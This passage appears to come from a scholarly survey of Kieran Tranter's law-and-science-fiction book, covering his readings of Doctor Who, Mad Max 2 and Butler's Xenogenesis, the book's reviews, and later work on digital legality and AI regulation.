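But the Doctor does sometimes interfere. In *The Waters of Mars* (2009), he decides that he controls the laws of time and rescues a woman whose death he knows to be a fixed part of history. Horrified by his claim to such power, she kills herself, which restores roughly the future he had tried to change. Nobody else could have stopped him. A lawyer, by contrast, takes instructions from a client, faces an opponent and can lose in front of a judge. The Time Lords put the Doctor on trial twice for interfering in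 other worlds, but he spends most of the series out of their reach.

*Doctor Who, Constitutional Values, and the Problems of Change*, a paper by a legal scholar, focuses on the people around the Doctor. They often object to his plans, with valid reasons, which lets viewers work through disagreements about a society's values. The scholar warns against relying on this too heavily, since constitutions mix high principles with technical rules and tend to change piecemeal. Both points matter for Tranter's ideal, because a lawyer who imitated the Doctor's self-restraint would still need other people who could overrule them, and would spend much of their time on technical rules that adventure stories have no reason to include.

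### Mad Max 2 and the legal scholar

Chapter 6 is about the people who write about law. Heidegger thought that modern technology had ended genuine scholarship, and he scorned the "research man" who no longer kept a library at home. Tranter replaces him with a research woman who searches cloud libraries on her phone during a committee meeting, on the bus, or late at night when the children are asleep. She can find and process material faster than Heidegger could have imagined. Tranter says she should use this ability to map the networks in which people live and show them where they have room to act.

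Tranter's own example is a map of Australian car culture, which he draws using George Miller's film *Mad Max 2* (1981). After the collapse of civilisation, a former policeman named Max drives through the outback looking for petrol. He finds settlers defending a small refinery against a gang, and eventually agrees to drive their tanker through the siege. The tanker turns out to contain sand, and the settlers escape with the fuel in other vehicles while the gang chases Max.

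In the film, a person without a vehicle and fuel is unlikely to survive. Tranter calls the combination of driver and car the human-automobile, and argues that in modern Australia it supports identity, myth and biopower. He first used a version of this scheme, with "power" instead of "biopower", in the article *Mad Max: The Car and Australian Governance*. Governance there means the techniques for knowing, ordering and managing individuals. The car helps others to identify its owner, and Hamner quotes Tranter's description of it as a "billboard, as the stand-in for the self". The car also carries national myths about future prosperity and possessing the land, and gives the state a way to act on people's bodies. The article's most serious example is the removal of Indigenous children from their families, in which Tranter finds that the car played a part.

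*That'll buff out*, an Indigenous study of Australian car culture, supports much of this. It cites earlier scholarship showing that cars were a means of state government fundamental to the colonisation of Aboriginal lands and peoples. It adds that cars matter to Indigenous Australians for mobility, identity and sovereignty. Tranter's theory needs cases like this, in which people use for their own purposes part of a network that once helped to dominate them.

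The discussion of driverless cars follows from the same map. Simmons reports Tranter's complaint that legal scholars usually treat autonomous and semi-autonomous cars as one-dimensional threats that law must control, and so repeat the Frankenstein myth. Legislators who deal only with crash liability may miss the roles cars already play. In words Simmons quotes, cars are "deeply located and expected by the politico-legal networks". Driverless cars could disrupt, for instance, the use of a driver's licence as a common proof of identity, the traffic stop as a common way to meet the police, and the driving test as a mark of adulthood.

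Someone injured by a driverless car still needs to know who will pay, and they cannot learn that from a theory of the car as myth. Tranter's argument is stronger if he means that liability is only one of the questions a legislature should ask. *The Robot and Human Futures*, a later article by Goding and Tranter, finds that scholars of robot law, influenced by twentieth-century science fiction, picture a robot as a single body separate from humans, although digital systems are increasingly hybrid and only partly embodied. This matters for liability too, because if a car's behaviour depends on a passenger, a remote operator and software that the manufacturer updates, a lawyer who looks for one responsible machine or driver may overlook others who share responsibility.

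Hamner enjoyed the observations about cars but was unsure what they had to do with legal scholarship, and he found the link to the scholar's mapping work "tenuous". Tranter answers in the Griffith essay that scholars have a duty to map networks in their complexity and identify opportunities for structured agency. The chapter is therefore meant as an example of good scholarship, and legal scholars need not imitate Max. Hamner knew this, since he quotes Tranter calling the map a "performative example", but he still found it unconvincing.

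Hamner's objection is stronger against Tranter's use of the film than against his use of cars. Legal scholars can plainly learn from how officials used cars to govern Indigenous families, and they could miss this by reading only traffic law. But *Mad Max 2* has no officials, licences or child-removal policy. The film suggests the categories of identity, myth and power, but nearly all the evidence comes from Australian history, so a scholar could have drawn much the same map without the film.

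Max is also a doubtful guide to conduct. In the 2009 discussion, Tranter listed *Mad Max 2* among the stories that repeat Hobbes's warning about life without government. In *Justice at the end of Fury Road*, Tranter (2020) went further and wrote that Max's heroism in the early films ends in "the conservative continuation of patriarchy". He preferred *Mad Max: Fury Road* (2015), in which a woman, Imperator Furiosa, leads the escape and then turns back to build a home in the place she fled. Tranter judges one myth better than another in that essay and gives a reason, and the argument of Part II depends on his being able to do so.

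### Can connection tell good from bad?

Simmons's complaint that the hopeful vision is "never fully explained" matters most here, because a reader who accepts Tranter's duty needs to know how to carry it out. The Griffith essay gives two versions of the standard for judging an action. Some of the thinkers Tranter follows ask whether the action makes the world more complex and creates more connections. Others appeal to the empathy that nodes feel for each other, which people can cultivate. The abstract of the *Xenogenesis* chapter adds the aim of nurturing life.

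Together these ideas deal well with extreme cases. The Cylons, who planned to exterminate humanity, and the Nazis, who murdered millions, both destroyed lives and relationships and denied empathy to their victims. Tranter can condemn them without a theory of human nature, and he can explain what is wrong with the hateful tweet. Connection alone is much less useful. A network of police informers and a hospital both connect people, and counting the links does not help anyone decide which to support. People tend to connect, but that does not prove that they should.

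The Oankali, from a story Tranter chose himself, are a harder case. They revere life, love difference and form new connections wherever they go. Some of them have unusually direct empathy because they can link with another person's nervous system and share what that person feels. In *Dawn*, the first novel, an Oankali named Nikanj overrides a man's refusal of sexual contact because it believes his body contradicts his words. It later makes Lilith pregnant without asking her. Nikanj does well by the standards of connection, empathy and nurturing life, yet it wrongs both of them because neither has consented.

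This is a general problem because of what Foucault called biopower. He argued that modern governments often exercise power by fostering life, through public health and the management of births, so a rule to nurture life may only endorse what such a government already does. For example, the fleet's abortion ban in *Battlestar Galactica* was meant to nurture life.

Tranter could reply that nodes are "radically unique", as he writes in the chapter on the Doctor. If nobody can take Lilith's place, Nikanj fails to respond to her in particular when it treats her as a source of children, however healthy those children are. This is probably his best defence. But if Lilith's uniqueness means that Nikanj must ask her first and accept a refusal, she has something very much like a right. Tranter distrusts talk of rights, and he rejects the fixed human nature on which liberals have often based them. His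 ethics still seems to need a right to refuse, though it may not have to base that right on a fixed human nature.

The book's closing chapter is more helpful on what it means to live inside technology. According to the publisher's summary, *Deserts and Technical Legality* (2018) starts from the common image of a technological world as an empty, uniform desert hostile to people. Tranter answers that real and fictional deserts are full of life, and that a home is a place people have learned to live in. Herbert imagined Arrakis as a web of living things, sand and human customs, and the Fremen make a home there through machines, skills and techniques. Even Butler's rainforest is a kind of desert for city people who do not know how to survive in it.

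This makes technological Being-in-the-world easier to understand, and it is a good answer to nostalgia, but it leaves open how the people in the desert should treat one another. Tranter comes close to this question when he says the victory celebrations at the end of *Fury Road* seem "partial", because the water may run out. If it starts to, the survivors will have to decide who gets what is left. Empathy will give them a reason to share the water, but it won't settle how much each person should get.

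## Reviews of the book and later scholarship

Reviewers complained more about how abstractly Tranter presents his ethics than about the ethics itself. Thomas Simmons and Everett Hamner both admired the book and largely accepted its central claim that law is technology.

### The reviews

Simmons, who teaches law at the University of South Dakota, most admires Tranter's ability to draw legal lessons from stories with no legal theme. He also likes the book's refusal of nihilism, since he would have expected the network to absorb its nodes. Simmons compares law to Frankenstein's creature because both tend to behave in ways their makers did not foresee, and to turn on them. This is easier to check than Tranter's claim that law is indifferent to ends. Cloning bans that named the technique used to create Dolly the sheep, and so missed newer ones, are a good example of law surprising its makers.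 But a legislature can amend a badly drafted ban, so the law in this example stays largely under its makers' control.

Hamner, a literary scholar at Western Illinois University, found the theory harder to get through. He writes that its bulk "sometimes holds its primary texts at such distance that they feel incidental". He suggests trying the four-page coda on deserts first, because anyone who enjoys its level of abstraction will like the rest. He thinks readers who dislike it may find Elizabeth Anker and Bernadette Meyler's collection *New Directions in Law and Literature* (2017) more accessible.

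His complaint fits some chapters better than others. Tranter's argument about *Battlestar Galactica* depends on who Hera's parents are, so he could not have made it with just any series. But the theory in the *Dune* chapter comes largely from Hobbes, and staying closer to the novels would have forced Tranter to deal with the legal limits on Paul.

Hamner, writing during Donald Trump's first presidency, was most intrigued by the contrast between liberal and authoritarian law in the *Xenogenesis* chapter. He saw a president who took offence at any check on his authority, and nearly half the country willing to redefine law to suit him. Tranter's account of authoritarian law describes that situation well. But Hamner objects as a liberal, because he wants law to constrain the ruler, and Tranter rejects the liberal account of law too. Tranter's account would help someone resisting such a president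 to understand the danger, but they would still need courts and rights.

Melissa de Zwart's review in the journal *Pólemos* (2022) begins with the launch of a SpaceX capsule in November 2020. The crew took a plush toy of the Child, a character from the *Star Wars* series *The Mandalorian*, and let it drift through the cabin to show that they had reached microgravity. They chose the toy to bring joy during the pandemic. De Zwart thinks the public's delight shows a strong emotional connection between science fiction and technology, which can interest people in science they would otherwise ignore. The example is a useful contrast to Tranter's chapter on cloning, where stories mostly frighten legislators.

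In the publisher's blurb, Arthur Cockfield of Queen's University in Ontario calls the book "a masterful examination" of life in an era full of old science fiction tropes. Publishers use endorsements to sell books, so his counts for less than a review. The blurb also quotes what Hamner most loved about the book but omits his objection.

### Was it the first?

The publisher calls the book "the first sustained examination of legality in science fiction". Simmons similarly writes that, within law and humanities, Tranter "occupies a vacant stage", though he mentions shorter readings by Peter Hutchings on *Blade Runner* and Thomas Giddens on *Judge Dredd*.

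Tranter was not the first to take law and science fiction seriously as a subject. Contreras (2022), in *Science Fiction and the Law*, cites a 1999 symposium on it, where the legal scholar Bruce Rockwood described science fiction as exploring "political, legal and ideological alternatives". MacNeil included some science fiction in *Lex Populi* in 2007, and the British legal scholar Mitchell Travis published an article on law and science fiction in 2011. Tranter may well have been the first to apply one theory of law to several works of science fiction in a single book.

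Contreras also suggests how fiction might influence legislation. He modelled his article on the list of novels that John Henry Wigmore, an American law dean, drew up for lawyers in 1908. He argues that a list of science fiction is useful because judges and policymakers rely partly on personal experience. Someone reforming mortgages will think about their own repayments, but almost nobody has experience of a new technology, so novels and films help to form policymakers' intuitions about it. This is a plausible mechanism for a weaker version of Tranter's claim about Dolly, in which fiction affects what legislators worry about.

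### From modern to digital legality

Tranter has done the most to develop the book's ideas. The book is mainly about modern law, which legislatures write in advance. *I, Archive* (2018), his chapter on the *Battlestar Galactica* prequel *Caprica*, describes the end of law's paper archive and the arrival of "digital legality", whose features are inhuman speed, autonomy and hybridity. He wants legal theorists to learn how such systems work and to establish "pause moments in the code" that let people take part. For instance, a benefits agency's software might wait to stop someone's payments until an official had read the file.

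In *Sisyphus and the Present* (2022), Tranter develops the contrast through Albert Camus's essay on Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock uphill for ever. Camus thought that modern people cope with a meaningless world by living for tomorrow, and he imagined Sisyphus happy because he had stopped doing so. Tranter finds the same attachment to tomorrow in modern law. A legislature changes a rule on a certain date, and the new rule lasts until the legislature changes it again. A contract turns past negotiations into future obligations. Both depend on writing that people can keep and interpret. Drawing on the American legal scholar Robert Cover, Tranter adds that judges' interpretations end in pain and sometimes death. He concludes that paper and trained lawyers form a "time-death machine", which restates the argument of his *Dune* chapter in terms of office work.

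Tranter argues that this sense of time disappears when software takes over. Automated decisions take effect almost at once, and distance hardly matters. Code and data replace texts that people interpret. Programmers add new layers on top of old code, which makes the system rigid, and machine learning relies on past data, which keeps the future like the past. He calls the result presentism, a continuous present in which people click and swipe as repetitively as Sisyphus but may lack his inner freedom. Tranter still hopes people will live richer lives because digital systems connect them.

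Some of this contrast is overdrawn. A company can change its platform's rules overnight, whereas the Australian Parliament took four years to allow therapeutic cloning. But old statutes can survive under layers of amendment, much as old code does. Predictive software also still involves speculation about the future. A bank that refuses a loan because its software predicts a default is acting on such speculation, as legislators did after Dolly. Tranter is more convincing about speed and the decline of writing, because people who cannot read the reasons for a decision have little basis for challenging it.

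The later work also makes the book seem dated. If digital legality is replacing modern law, the sovereign and statutes discussed in Part I belong to a legal order that was already in decline when the book appeared. Tranter's idea of the person as a node never depended on paper, so it holds up better.

Arvidsson and Tranter (2026), in *Ordering of Human-Artificial Intelligent Constructs*, apply the book's argument to artificial intelligence. They find that most legal writing on AI follows one of two narratives. In the first, AI will bring abundance if the state protects property and contracts. In the second, it will cause harm unless the state regulates it, as the European Union does in its AI Act. Both narratives treat AI as an object separate from people, as Tranter complained the Frankenstein myth does. Arvidsson and Tranter draw on Haraway and Heidegger for an alternative in which humans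 and machines shape each other. They do not cite *Living in Technical Legality*, though the book's ideas are easy to recognise in the paper.

One project they introduce is an art installation by Joaquín Santuber, Mariana Costa Morais and Kristina Tica about the AI Act's requirement of human oversight. Software picks out supposed threats in video images, and people respond by pressing big red buttons. The project bears directly on pause moments, because a pause in the code is of little use to someone who can only press a button. Arvidsson and Tranter describe the experience as alienating and exhausting, although the installation also shows people and machines forming each other.

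Tranter's welcome for hybrids has limits. In 2026 Tranter, Creagh and Crawley published *Welcome to the 'Slop-verse'*, an angry editorial in *Law, Technology and Humans* about academic writing by language models. They accuse Big Tech of "killing a form of knowledge that we value" and ask for creative, imperfect work by humans. Their objection that the models reduce the diversity of voices in universities fits the book's ethics. But they also draw a firm line between human and machine authors, although Tranter had treated the line between humans and machines as gone in his chapter on *Battlestar Galactica*.

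### The symposium and the collections

Tranter has also helped to organise the wider field. *Jurisprudence of the Future* (Green, Travis and Tranter, 2022) introduces a symposium of nine articles in the journal he edits. It cites the book once, in passing, for the remark that science fiction offers space for new forms of legality and justice. It also quotes a 1902 lecture in which H. G. Wells contrasted the lawyer, who must always refer back to precedent, with a "legislative" mind that attacks the established order. Tranter's theory of law as an instrument for making the future fits Wells's legislative mind much better than his lawyer.

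Several contributors are more interested in justice than in what law is. Travis argues that liberalism is unusual among theories of justice because it treats justice as already achieved, while the others treat it as something to strive for. Folúkẹ́ Adébísí uses Butler's novel *Kindred* to examine how the logic of slavery persists, and Zoe Tongue uses Butler's work to expose reproductive injustice. Adébísí and Tongue begin with wrongs done to particular groups of people, a starting point that Tranter's ethics of connection could use.

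In 2024 Alex Green, Travis and Tranter edited two collections. The contributors to *Cultural Legal Studies of Science Fiction* read novels, films, series and games as legal theory. *Science Fiction as Legal Imaginary* is about the images of the future that science fiction gives lawyers, with sections on space, the digital and corporations. De Zwart, who had reviewed Tranter's book, co-wrote a chapter on "evil" companies in outer space. Green, Travis and Tranter (2024) hold in their introduction to the second collection, *The legal imaginary and science fiction*, that law has no meaning or purchase outside its culture.

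In his chapter on the "magnitudes" of law and science fiction, Tranter separates claims that his 2018 book tends to merge. Critics can read stories for their ideas about law, as he did with *Dune*. Science fiction can also influence how lawyers picture a technology, as pulp space opera did for the first generation of space lawyers. He also finds science fiction within legal theory itself, in H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), a classic of legal positivism. The distinction is helpful because the claims need different evidence. Showing that legislators borrowed from novels takes evidence such as committee records, not a persuasive reading of *Dune*, and such records cannot show that the reading is wrong.

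Another contributor, Dent (2024), doubts in *There is no 'I' in law* how much science fiction can teach lawyers about the future, because it rarely describes law much different from that of the late twentieth century. This barely weakens Tranter's use of science fiction to expose the assumptions of modern law, since stories that copy existing law also copy its assumptions. It is a bigger problem for his search for new ways to live under law, since few stories offer an alternative, and few readers would want to be governed by Butler's Oankali, who are an exception.

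The term "technical legality" seems to be little used outside Tranter's own work. Baade disputes the *Dune* chapter but does not address the larger theory. Tranter (2021), reviewing *Technology* by the Australian scholars Penny Crofts and Honni van Rijswijk, cites *Living in Technical Legality* to dispute their view of Haraway and Braidotti as technological optimists, and says that both are deeply ambivalent. He otherwise praises Crofts and van Rijswijk, who build their theory on history, including the slave trade and the growth of negligence law alongside industrial capitalism. Their approach avoids the weak link that Hamner found in the *Mad Max 2* chapter, because their evidence comes from the same law that the theory is meant to explain.

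### Ellul and Fairfield on law as technology

Other writers have called law a technology without drawing on science fiction. In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" for any method people adopt for its efficiency, in law and administration as well as in factories. He warned that law run as technique replaces justice with order, because nobody can reduce justice to a procedure.

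Tranter agrees that law has become technical, and his study with Goding of Australian cloning law could almost illustrate Ellul's fear. But the hardback's cover copy contrasts the book with the familiar story of "the human swallowed by the machine" and promises warmth and diversity inside the machine. Ellul, who was also a Christian theologian, judged technique by values from outside it, while Tranter thinks there is no outside. Ellul can therefore say more plainly what is wrong with a law that serves poison gas as readily as silk blouses, but Tranter's structured agency better explains how people caught up in technique could change it.

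The American law professor Joshua Fairfield is more optimistic in *Runaway Technology* (2021). He argues that law is a social technology, which people build out of language and shared fictions such as money and nations, and that it can keep up with other technologies because people can find new language for living together. Tranter also denies that law stands outside technology and lags behind it, but he distrusts the goal of keeping up. *From Law and Technology to Law as Technology* treats the "ceaseless calls" for law to keep up as part of the habit of legislating for imagined futures.

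Fairfield starts with people who cooperate, whereas Tranter starts with a sovereign who commands. Fairfield can therefore account more easily for custom, which Tranter's thesis leaves out. But cooperation is no better than connection as a way to distinguish good law from bad, since people also cooperate to oppress others.

Each theory explains a different part of the Australian cloning law. Fairfield could point out that Parliament acted before anyone had cloned a human being, so the law was not too slow. Ellul could reply that Parliament created a licensing system and left the moral status of the embryo unsettled. Tranter best explains why Parliament was so concerned in 2002 with human clones that did not exist.
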